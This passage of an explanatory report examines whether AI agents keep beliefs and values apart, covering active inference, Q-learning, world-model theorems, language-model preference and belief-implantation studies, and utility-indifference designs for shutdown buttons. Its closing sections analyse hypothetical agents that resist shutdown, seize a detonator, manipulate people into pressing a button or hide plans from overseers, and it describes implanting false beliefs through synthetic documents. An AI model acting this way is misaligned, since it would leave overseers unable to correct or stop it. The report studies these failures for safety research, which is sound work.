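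Friston and colleagues have also appealed to the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. In its simplest form, the theorem shows that a decision rule is the best one for some prior if no other rule does better in one state without doing worse in another. So if an agent follows such a rule, we can always find prior beliefs under which its choices are best.

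However, the theorem doesn't remove values. It identifies which prior makes a rule best for a given table of losses, and those losses are values. With different losses, a different prior could make the same rule best, as in the example of the two walkers and their umbrellas.

### Where the interest in information comes from

If the bonus for information followed from the free energy principle, that would be an important argument for active inference. The usual reasoning is that an agent that minimises free energy must expect to keep doing so, and must therefore choose acts that keep free energy low. Since it doesn't know what it will observe, it has to minimise the expected value of free energy.

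Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept most of this reasoning but show that it leads to a different formula. Ordinary free energy has two parts. One rewards beliefs that explain the observations accurately, and the other penalises beliefs for moving far from where they started. When they extend this formula to the future, it penalises learning a lot, whereas expected free energy rewards it. They show that expected free energy equals their formula minus the information gain, so it favours gaining information by construction.

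In the berry example, their formula gives scores of 1.20 for bush A, 1.20 for bush B and 0.98 for bush C. The forager would therefore choose bush C, as it would if it maximised expected utility with ln C(o) as its utility.

Millidge and colleagues accept that rewarding an agent for gathering information can be useful. They propose another formula, the divergence between everything the agent predicts, including hidden states, and everything it desires. This formula has the same term for information gain, but it also rewards unpredictable observations. In the berry example, bushes A, B and C score 0.51, 0.51 and 0.31, so the forager again chooses C, which has the lowest score. A and B tie because A's advantage from being informative equals B's advantage from being unpredictable.

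Later research has not settled the question. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues compare four formulas in use for expected free energy. They can recover all four from the one used for the forager, but they find no rigorous justification for starting there. They can justify starting from a formula that compares predicted and preferred hidden states instead of observations, but it recovers only two of the four. They also discuss a derivation by Friston and colleagues under which the formulas agree, but it assumes almost no random noise, so that states and observations carry the same information.

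### Two distributions

A more basic objection is that the agent needs one distribution for what it predicts and another for what it prefers. Suppose we gave the forager only one, so that it predicted a sweet berry with probability 0.9 whichever bush it chose. Its predictions would match its preferences, and every bush would have a risk of zero. The forager would have no reason to prefer a bush with sweeter berries, and its predictions would be wrong about all three bushes.

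Millidge and colleagues raise a version of this problem. They question how an agent could work out what is actually happening, or what its actions will do, if its only model is biased towards what it wants. They suggest that the agent keep an accurate model for this purpose and make a temporary biased copy to represent its desires. They add that the usual version of active inference also seems to need two models, although researchers don't always present it that way.

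Champion and colleagues use separate notation for the forecast distribution, which describes the agent's best predictions, and the target distribution, which describes what it wants to reach. They criticize some earlier papers for writing P(o) both for the probability of an observation under the agent's model and for how much the agent prefers it. Nothing in the theory makes these two quantities equal, although the shared notation made them look like one.

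They also prove that if the forecast and the target share too much, the agent must prefer each hidden state exactly as much as it expected it beforehand. The two can safely agree about how likely each observation is in each hidden state, since what a ripe berry tastes like doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But suppose they also agree about how likely each hidden state is given each observation. By Bayes' rule, the odds of two states after an observation are their prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the observation is in one state than in the other. If the forecast and the target have the same final odds and the same multipliers, they must also have the same prior odds.

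Even sharing only the harmless part restricts what the agent can prefer. In another of their examples, there are two hidden states and two observations, and each state produces its own typical observation 60% of the time, so no mixture of states can produce the first observation more than 60% of the time. If the designer enters a preference of 0.8 for that observation, the matching preferences for the two states are 2 and −1, which can't be probabilities. The designer can avoid this by stating preferences over states alone or observations alone, but can't choose both freely. A utility function doesn't have this restriction, because an agent can assign any utility to an observation, however rarely it occurs.

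The tests from the beginning of this report also support the objection. If the forager learns that only 30% of the berries on bush C are ripe, its forecast changes but its target stays at 0.9. If a designer reverses the target so that sour has a probability of 0.9, the forager wants different berries but still predicts that 60% of those on C are sweet. So we can edit the forecast or the target without changing the other, just as with P and U. In this form, active inference expresses values as probabilities but stores them separately from beliefs.

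Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, who defend the theory, also argue that active inference models of decision-making contain desires, even though the mathematics has no term with that name. They think the theory describes what we ordinarily call beliefs and desires and doesn't replace those concepts. This seems right for agents like the forager.

### When predictions and preferences move together

The two distributions can coincide in special circumstances. Friston and colleagues sometimes define the target as the distribution a system settles into over the long run. For a healthy person at home, the body's usual temperature and its preferred temperature are then the same by definition. But Champion and colleagues point out that a system isn't always in this settled state. Someone who has just fallen into a cold lake should predict that their body temperature will fall while still preferring 37°C.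 They need that preference to guide their actions when the two differ.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed in 2025 that an agent's goals and beliefs use the same concepts and so change together. The forager illustrates how this could happen even if its forecast and its target are separate distributions. Both use the categories "sweet" and "sour". If the forager discovers that some sweet berries are poisonous, it will have to divide "sweet" into two categories in both distributions. Its new forecast depends on how common the poisonous berries are, but their frequency doesn't determine how to divide the 0.9 in its target. Shared concepts therefore link goals to beliefs without making it possible to derive one from the other.

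Beliefs and values merge more closely if the agent learns its preferences from experience. Da Costa and colleagues note that learning in active inference can change the target distribution as well as the agent's model of the world. Suppose the forager stores its target as counts, starting with nine sweet berries and one sour one, and adds every berry it eats. After it eats ten sour berries, the counts are nine sweet and eleven sour, and its preferred probability of sweet has fallen from 0.9 to 0.45. It now slightly prefers sour berries, although nobody edited its values. The same ten berries also changed its predictions about the bush they came from. A designer who wanted the forager to learn about bushes without changing its preferences would have to stop it from updating the target.

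## Do trained networks store beliefs and values separately?

The forager that learned its preferences from what it ate got new predictions and new wants from the same ten berries. Some agents trained by reinforcement go further and keep a single number for both. In Q-learning, the agent stores a number Q(s,a) for each act a in each state s. This number estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent does a and then acts as well as it can. When an act takes it from s to a new state s′ and yields a reward r, the agent updates its estimate:

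Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here α sets how fast the agent learns, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the acts available in s′. The agent moves Q(s,a) towards what s′ turned out to be worth, but never records that a led to s′. Q(s,a) therefore depends both on where the act leads and on how good it is to be there, and nobody can tell from the number how much is due to each.

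### A maze in which the cheese moves

Suppose the left door in a maze leads to a red room with one box, which holds cheese worth 8, and the right door leads to a blue room with one box, which holds a crust worth 3. With no discounting, a fully trained Q-learner assigns a value of 8 to the left door and 3 to the right door.

The experimenter moves the cheese to the blue box, so that box's contents are now worth 11, and then puts the agent straight into each room until it has learned what the boxes hold. Its estimates for opening the boxes are now 0 and 11. But its estimates for the doors are still 8 and 3, because it hasn't gone through either door since the change. Back at the start, it goes left. If α is 0.5, its estimate for the left door falls to 4, so it goes left again. The estimate then falls to 2, so the agent goes right on the third run.

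An agent with a separate world model stores which door leads to which room in one place and the value of each box in another. It goes right on the first run because it can combine what it already knew about the doors with what it has just learned about the boxes.

Psychologists call this a revaluation test. They change what an outcome is worth, without giving the subject any new experience of the act that produces it, and see whether behaviour changes at once. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after eating the earned food and others ill after eating the free food. They then gave the lever back but had it deliver nothing, so no rat could learn anything new about pressing. The rats with an aversion to the earned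 food pressed less than the others, so they must have stored what the lever produced.

In 1982 Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back when the food lost its value, but rats that had made 500 carried on pressing. So the same kind of animal can apparently pass or fail the test, depending on how long it has trained. The argument about the dog and the hot poker was about the same distinction, and abolishing the dog's pain would also be a revaluation test.

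### Designs in between

In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed an agent that partly separates beliefs from values. For each state and act, it stores how often it expects to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. These predictions are called a successor representation. To value an act, the agent multiplies each expected visit by the reward in that state and adds the results. In the maze, it predicts that the left door leads to one visit to the red box and none to the blue box. When the cheese moves, it applies the new rewards to the same predictions and immediately chooses the right door.

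The agent does worse if the experimenter swaps the boxes between the rooms, leaving their contents inside. It may learn in the red room that the blue box is now there, but its prediction at the start still connects the left door to the red box.

| Agent | What it stores | Cheese moves between boxes | Boxes swap rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | The worth of each act | Has to relearn | Has to relearn |
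| Successor representation | Expected visits, and rewards | Adjusts at once | Has to relearn |
| World model | Each step's result, and rewards | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |

The expected visits depend on the agent's habits, so even they aren't pure belief. Suppose the red room had a second box that the agent never opened. The agent's expected visits to that box would be zero, so if the cheese moved there, the left door would seem worthless.

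Other agents have a world model but train it only to predict value. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, trains its model to predict rewards, future value and its own choice of move. The model doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a general account of such models. They call two models value equivalent if they agree on the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, for every policy in a given set and every assignment of values to states in another.

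A model can meet this standard and still be wrong about the world. Suppose a door leads to a room worth 8 or a room worth 0, with equal odds. A model in which the door always leads to a third room, worth 4, gives the door the correct value. But if the third room's worth rises to 6, the door's value in the model also rises to 6, while its true value is still 4. Requiring the model to give the door the correct value under several sets of room values removes such errors. With three possible rooms, the model has only two free probabilities, since all three must add up to 1, and two suitably different sets of room values determine both. Drèze's archer example uses the same algebra in reverse, deriving the archer's utilities from varied probabilities.

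### A bonus or a hopeful guess

In Q-learning, a trainer can also replace a reward with an expectation. Trainers often speed up learning by adding rewards for progress, a practice called shaping, but poorly chosen bonuses can teach an agent to collect them and neglect the task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. The trainer gives each state a score Φ for how promising it is and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′.

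Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, proves that the trainer can get the same effect without any bonuses. It is enough to add Φ(s) to the agent's starting estimate for every act in s. For example, let the start of the maze have a score of 2 and the red room a score of 6, with all other estimates at zero, no discounting and α = 0.5. Both learners go through the left door for the first time:

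| | Learner with bonuses | Learner with hopeful estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the left door | 0 | 2 |
| Best estimate in the red room | 0 | 6 |
| Reward for this move | 6 − 2 = 4 | 0 |
| Error in the estimate | 4 + 0 − 0 = 4 | 0 + 6 − 2 = 4 |
| New estimate for the left door | 2 | 4 |

Both estimates rise by 2, so the gap between them stays at 2. Wiewiora shows by induction that the gap stays the same for as long as the learners have the same experiences. In any one state, the hopeful learner's estimates are all higher by the same amount. If the learners choose acts by the differences between estimates, as almost all reinforcement learning methods do, they are equally likely to choose any given act next.

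During learning, no observer could tell a learner that receives bonuses from one that starts with high estimates, even though a bonus looks like a change to what the agent values and a high starting estimate looks like optimism. If the trainer later stops giving the bonuses, the first learner's estimates no longer fit the rewards it gets and it has to relearn them, while nothing changes for the second. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict" and cites work in which some kinds of shaping provably speed up agents that learn a model.

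### What success at many goals requires

The Q-learner in the maze needed no world model because it was trained to maximise only one reward. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent must learn a world model if it is good at enough different goals.

Their theorem is about environments with a finite number of states, at least two acts, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. The agent can see the whole state, and its choices aren't random. It receives its goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. Suppose that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy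 then determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 101, and about 0.02 for depth 1,001.

The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a sticky door opens with the same unknown probability each time the agent tries it. An observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then get through the door at most r times in ten tries, or press a red button and then get through more than r times. The button it presses first shows which option it is pursuing. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of getting through at most twice is 0.38, and the chance of getting through at most three times is 0.65. The best agent therefore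 presses red when r is 2 and green when r is 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.26 and 0.35. This range narrows with more tries and widens if the agent makes mistakes.

If the agent's only goal is to get through the door eventually, it can just keep trying. That is the best policy whether the door opens 10% or 90% of the time, so we can learn almost nothing about what the agent knows from its behaviour. The either-or goals change while the door stays the same, so the agent can choose well every time only if its choices depend on how often the door really opens. Having many goals isn't enough if they are all short-term, though. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal that concerns only the next step even if we can't work out any useful limits on the transition probabilities from its policy.

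In the earlier sections, observers couldn't recover an agent's beliefs from its choices because they didn't know its utilities. Here the observer sets the goals, which removes that problem. But the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent stores it in one place. An enormous table with the right act for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem. To change such an agent's belief about the sticky door, an editor would have to change every entry that depended on the door. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that the agent uses the model to plan.

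They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

Later papers have changed the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose at random or see only part of the state. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the original theorem's requirement that an agent succeed at every goal, although its proof needs only n goals. They prove that an agent with a suboptimal policy that depends only on the current state and the goal will fall below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They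 propose testing one transition at a time. With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 10, their error bound is about 0.08, compared with 0.23 from the original theorem. However, their procedure compares the agent's answers with the true probability, so it can certify a belief only where somebody already knows that probability.

### One distribution over text

A language model also takes many goals as input, in the form of instructions. Developers first train it to predict text, then usually tune it with rewards for answers that people like, often with a penalty for drifting from the original model. With this penalty, the best result is the exponential policy derived earlier, with the original model as the default. The tuned model's probability π(x) of producing a text x is proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), where π₀(x) is the original model's probability, r(x) is the reward and β is the temperature.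 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that tuning with this penalty approximates Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the reward serves as the log likelihood, which measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours each possibility.

Suppose somebody asks when a bakery opens, and the original model answers "eight" 60% of the time and "nine" 40% of the time. If raters prefer "nine" and it earns β ln 3 more reward than "eight", the tuned model answers "nine" two thirds of the time. The original model would reach the same probabilities by updating on a notice that was three times as likely to appear if the bakery opened at nine as if it opened at eight. Nobody can tell from the tuned probabilities alone whether the model has learned about the bakery or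 about the raters.

Somebody who also has the original model can do better. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rearranges the formula:

r(x) = β ln[π(x)/π₀(x)] + a constant for each prompt

This lets developers train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without building a separate reward model. They can also recover the reward differences by comparing the tuned model with the original. In the example, tuning multiplied the probability of "nine" by 1.67 and that of "eight" by 0.56, a ratio of 3. But the comparison recovers only what the tuning added. The original model learned from people who wrote about what they liked as well as what they knew, and its probabilities already combine the two.

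The formula also describes only the answers of an ideally tuned model. A network might represent the bakery's hours and the raters' tastes in different places and combine them only when it answers. Finding out whether language models do something like this requires experiments.

### Do stated beliefs and preferences predict choices?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in 23 language models. They asked the models to choose between two outcomes at a time, from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes violated Transitivity.

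The models also combined their preferences with probabilities. As models got larger, the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their odds, even when the model had to estimate those odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average over the possible candidates. In another experiment, two starting situations could each lead to a good or bad ending, and larger models valued each situation more in line with its likely ending. This pattern disappeared when the experimenters used unrealistic probabilities.

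We would expect these results from a model with separate beliefs and values, but a fully trained Q-learner would produce them too, because it also values the left door according to where it leads. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to change the value of an ending and see whether the value of the starting situation changed with it. Mazeika and colleagues also found that they could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. This shows that the network represents utilities, but not that it stores them separately from its beliefs.

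It is also unclear how much these utilities guide behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility just over 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that promising models outcomes they ranked highly did not motivate better work. Urging the models to try harder did improve their output, so they weren't already doing their best. The models may have wanted the outcomes but not believed the promise. The paper reports further experiments against alternative explanations and concludes that the usual ways of eliciting preferences don't find desires that motivate a model.

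In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. They then worked out which penalties for each kind of mistake would best explain the choices. If we ignore deferral, a model that starts diagnosing illness at a probability of 20% behaves as if missing an illness were four times as bad as a false alarm.

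This inference assumes that the model acts on the probability it states. If it acted on a probability of one third whenever it reported 20%, the same choice would imply a cost ratio of only two. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tested this assumption on medical diagnosis tasks. Stated probabilities often left out information that affected the models' decisions, although the failures were small for the strongest models. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were approximately rational given their own estimates of success.

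Yamin and colleagues then tried to change one component at a time. Some prompts gave the model a new set of costs, and others gave it the correct probability. If beliefs and values are separate, it should be possible to predict each prompt's effect by changing one component and holding the other fixed. A model told that a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm should start diagnosing illness when its probability reaches 10%. The inferred costs helped to predict how much the prompts would improve decisions. But all four model configurations, including two of GPT-5, had trouble adopting the costs they were given and describing the costs they acted on. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a tendency to revert to their own preferences.

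Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report the strongest evidence so far that capable models act on a stable belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether to test a patient for kidney disease
- whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf
- which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher result

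Each case had 16 prompts. Models had to give a probability in response to some and a decision in response to others. The decision prompts differed in what was at stake and how this was worded. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above 33%, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet at 2 to 1. These three instructions are equivalent for an agent that maximises expected utility.

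Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number for each case. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation. The predictions remained accurate for kinds of instruction and whole subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the method. They were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two numbers per case did not detectably improve the predictions.

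This is close to what Richens and colleagues' theorem would predict, since the stakes vary and the belief stays the same. It seems to conflict with the problems Yamin and colleagues found, but the models and tasks differed, and their choices included deferral. A model's answers can also be predictable without following the instructed stakes exactly. A single fitted number could not separate a model's belief from caution if tuning had made the model overstate every risk by the same amount, because all 16 answers would shift together.

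### Giving a model a false belief

If a network's beliefs are separate from its values, changing a belief should change every choice that depends on it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in language models to see how far the effects spread. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods:

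- a prompt written to be as convincing as possible
- a direct edit to the parts of the network associated with the fact
- further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, from a world where the fact is true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages

The direct edits mostly failed to affect anything beyond the edited fact. Prompts and synthetic documents both affected related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. But prompted models often gave up the false belief when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept it, even after the researchers told them their training had included something false, or had another model argue against them for four turns. Letting a model reason for longer made almost no difference.

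The effect was weaker for claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise true statements from the network's internal activity. These probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. Probes trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones.

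So developers can give a model a belief that affects its choices in many contexts. Separate storage would also require the model's values to stay the same, and there is a small sign that they may not. Unless the researchers marked the synthetic documents with a tag and mixed in ordinary text, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. The training had changed what the model chose to talk about as well as what it believed. Slocum and colleagues note that they studied only factual beliefs and leave implanting beliefs about what is good to future work.

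### Text about how AIs behave

Beliefs and values may be impossible to separate when a language model learns how AIs typically behave, because it is also learning about systems like itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text containing different amounts of discussion about AI. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AIs made the models behave noticeably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

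The documents described behaviour, yet they changed what the models did. One explanation resembles active inference: the model predicts what an AI would do next and its prediction is its action, so changing the prediction also changes the goal. Alternatively, the documents may have given the models more good examples to copy, without any belief about AIs playing a part. One could distinguish these explanations by presenting the same descriptions as fiction, or as facts about a very different kind of AI. This relabelling should weaken the effect if beliefs about what AIs do are responsible, but should matter much less if the models are copying examples.

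### A revaluation test for language models

None of these experiments repeats Adams and Dickinson's rat test on a language model. Suppose a developer rewards a model for booking the Harbour Hotel, whose only advantage over its rivals is its cooked breakfast. The developer then teaches the model, in training that never mentions hotels, that cooked breakfasts are bad for its users. A second model gets the same training about something that only a rival hotel offers. The developer then asks both to book a room. If the first model immediately books the Harbour Hotel less often than the second does, it has stored why the hotel was worth booking. If it continues as before, the rewards may only have strengthened a habit of booking the hotel, as apparently happened with lever pressing in the rats after 500 presses.

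Researchers could test the belief in the same way, by training a copy of the original model on documents reporting that the Harbour Hotel no longer serves breakfast. The model should then book the hotel less often, but the value it places on cooked breakfasts should stay the same. A network that stores beliefs and values separately should pass both tests. Researchers could also look inside the network, since probes have found signs of utilities in some models and of implanted facts in others. They would need to find both in one model, alter each in turn and check that the other didn't change.

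Putting the news about breakfasts in the prompt would be easier, but it wouldn't test whether the model stores beliefs and values separately. The model could work out a new answer from the prompt even if its earlier training had given it only a habit of booking one hotel.

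## When does changing an AI's values have the same effect as changing its beliefs?

A designer who wants an agent to ignore some possibility could either make the agent certain that it won't happen or change the agent's values so that it doesn't care about that possibility. The two edits can lead to the same behaviour because, as the two walkers showed, choices depend only on the products of probabilities and utilities. Researchers have used this mostly to try to design an AI that wouldn't stop people from switching it off.

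Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person ready to detonate explosives if it turns against people. The precaution may achieve little, because an AI planning to do so would first take control of the explosives. But if the AI didn't care whether they went off, it would have no reason to take control of them, since a plan that leaves them alone is simpler and more likely to work.

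In Armstrong's method, a single random event, such as a quantum measurement, sets off the explosives. The method shifts the utility of the worlds where they go off so that their average utility equals that of the worlds with the same history where they don't. The designer needs access to the AI's utility function but doesn't have to understand it. Armstrong prefers a quantum event because its probability stays constant whatever the AI learns. If the AI became certain that the explosives would go off, the formula for the shift would divide zero by zero.

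In a LessWrong discussion of the idea, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader pointed out that the designer could get the same result by giving the explosion a prior probability of zero. Armstrong agreed, but objected that the AI would then "believe impossible things". An AI that worked out what people had done to its prior might try to change it back. The reader also doubted that either edit would help much, because the AI would still hide its plans from the person with the detonator, who might have other ways to stop it, such as calling the power plant.

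### Events the agent can't influence

The equivalence is exact in one simple case. Suppose an agent's utility is a constant c whenever event B occurs, whatever the agent does. If B has probability p, the expected utility of an act a is

EU(a) = p c + (1 − p) E[U | a, not B]

If p is the same for every act, so is the first term, and the factor 1 − p only changes the scale. The agent so ranks its acts by how well they turn out if B doesn't occur, as it would if it were certain that B was impossible. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief". For example, an agent that gets the same reward whatever it does if a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds.

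The main example is a robot that gives wristbands to customers at the door of a concert and later serves drinks. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks 1% of customers at random, corrects any wristband mistakes and deducts a point for each one. Half of the customers are old enough to drink, and two thirds of customers look their age. The robot does best by giving everybody a wristband, which earns it 0.99 points per customer, compared with about 0.50 if it goes by looks.

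Now suppose the robot gets zero for every customer the human doesn't check. Among checked customers, giving a wristband to someone who looks old enough is worth ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ of a point on average, and giving one to someone who looks too young is worth ⅓ − ⅔ = −⅓. Refusing a wristband is worth zero either way. The robot therefore gives wristbands only to customers who look old enough, as if a human were checking everyone, although it still knows that humans check only one customer in a hundred.

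### Oracles that answer as if nobody will read them

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the same method to an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. Such an AI could still choose answers that manipulate its readers. In the paper's design, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits until the facts are known and rewards the oracle for accuracy. When people read the answer, the oracle gets zero reward whatever it said. It therefore gives the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

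They trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, investors and customers reacted, and the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on the ones people read, because it was predicting what profits would be without any reaction. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its answers could instead predict 10.5 for the same company, which would come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

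The method works only for questions whose answers the automatic system can check without anyone reading them. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment even when nobody reads the answer.

An oracle that believed nobody would read its answers would say the same things, but it would keep observing events it considered impossible. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an alternative in which answers go unread only in the model the oracle uses for planning. Like the forager with a temporary biased copy of its model, the oracle can plan with a false assumption and keep an accurate model for other purposes.

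### A button the agent can influence

A shutdown button is harder to deal with because the agent can affect how likely people are to press it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out five requirements for an agent with such a button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, without trying to prevent or cause a press. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its ordinary goal.

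Suppose act a is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and carries a 0.5 chance of a press. Act b is worth 8 and carries no chance of a press. The agent's choice depends on the utility it gets when somebody presses:

| Utility after a press | Value of act a | Value of act b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | b, to avoid a press |
| 20 | 15 | 8 | a, to invite a press |
| What the agent would have expected from the act without a press | 10 | 8 | a, for its ordinary value |

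With a utility of 20, the agent would prefer an act that was worth nothing in itself but made a press 90% likely, since this scores 18. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately do harm to get people to press the button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends agents that want to shut down, partly because such an agent would switch itself off if it escaped human control. The paper acknowledges the problem of manipulation but argues that the problem isn't so serious.

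No single number works for every act. With a utility of 10 after a press, an act that is otherwise worth 2 but makes a press 90% likely scores 9.2, which is better than b. Soares and colleagues therefore add a payment that depends on the act. Let N be the agent's ordinary utility and S a utility that rewards shutting down. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets S plus

E[N | a, no press] − E[S | a, press]

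The expected utility of every act is then E[N | a, no press], and the chance of a press makes no difference.

The agent still shuts down when it should. Suppose S is 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. After act a, the payment is 10 − 1 = 9, so if somebody presses the button, shutting down is worth 1 + 9 = 10 and carrying on is worth 0 + 9 = 9. Until somebody presses the button, this agent acts exactly like one that is certain nobody will. But an agent with that certainty would need separate instructions for what to do after a press, because its beliefs rule a press out.

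### Making bad news impossible

The payment gives the agent an incentive to arrange for its shutdown button to be pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin is worth 5. The agent can also build a small mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the payment after a press is based on a utility of 10. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, although it doesn't affect the coin. More generally, the agent may take wild gambles and arrange for the button to be pressed in every case but the best one.

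Whether the two changes have the same effect depends on which false belief the payment imitates. An agent that thought the coin was fair but the button could never work would expect the arm to fail after tails, so it would see no benefit in building it. The payment instead makes the agent act like one that infers "heads" from "no press". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might avoid the problem.

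A reader in the earlier discussion raised a similar objection, about an agent that buys a lottery ticket and arranges to die if it loses. Armstrong replied that his version compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event. By then the ticket has already lost, so the agent gets what it would have expected if it had lost and survived. Similarly, if the arm worked through such an event, the payment after tails would be based on tails, and building the arm would be worth only 5. But this requires that the agent can't influence the event's probability, and an agent can usually influence a person's decision to press a button.

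### Where the two edits come apart

Changing the agent's values leaves its predictions intact. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent has a fault, and engineers press the button in 80% of the cases where it does and never otherwise. If the designer makes the agent certain that nobody will press, and it adjusts its other beliefs to match, its probability of a fault falls to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. A compensated agent, whose values are changed instead, can still report a 50% chance of a fault and a 40% chance of a press, but it won't act on those figures. Like the agent with the false belief, it will pay no more than about 17p for a ticket worth £1 if there is a fault.

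The edits also differ when the agent gathers information. Suppose a designer gives the agent a very low probability of a press, say 0.1%, because certainty is hard to instil. The agent then sees an engineer walking towards the button, which is 10,000 times as likely if a press is coming as if it isn't. The agent's probability of a press rises to 91%, and it now has a reason to stop the engineer. A compensated agent may be just as sure what the engineer is about to do, but it has nothing to gain by interfering, or by finding out whether the engineer is coming.

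In a long plan, compensation needs more adjustment than a belief does. If the agent's prospects improve from 10 to 15 and the compensation doesn't change, the agent has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed. Soares and colleagues note that the designer needs to specify compensation for every point the agent might reach in the plan. An agent certain that nobody will ever press the button needs no such adjustments.

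The timing of the compensatory reward matters too. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a naive version that gives the agent a reward equal to the value it expects once it has reached a state where people can press the button. The agent may still have an incentive to avoid that state or to turn itself into an agent without a button.

Neither edit gives the agent a reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. If software that ignores the button has a utility of 10 and software that obeys it has 9.99, the agent chooses the first kind, however dangerous it would be for the machines to keep running after the button is pressed. The added utility makes up for any loss under S, so the agent won't give up even a little utility to prepare for a shutdown. An agent certain that nobody would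 press the button would make the same choice.

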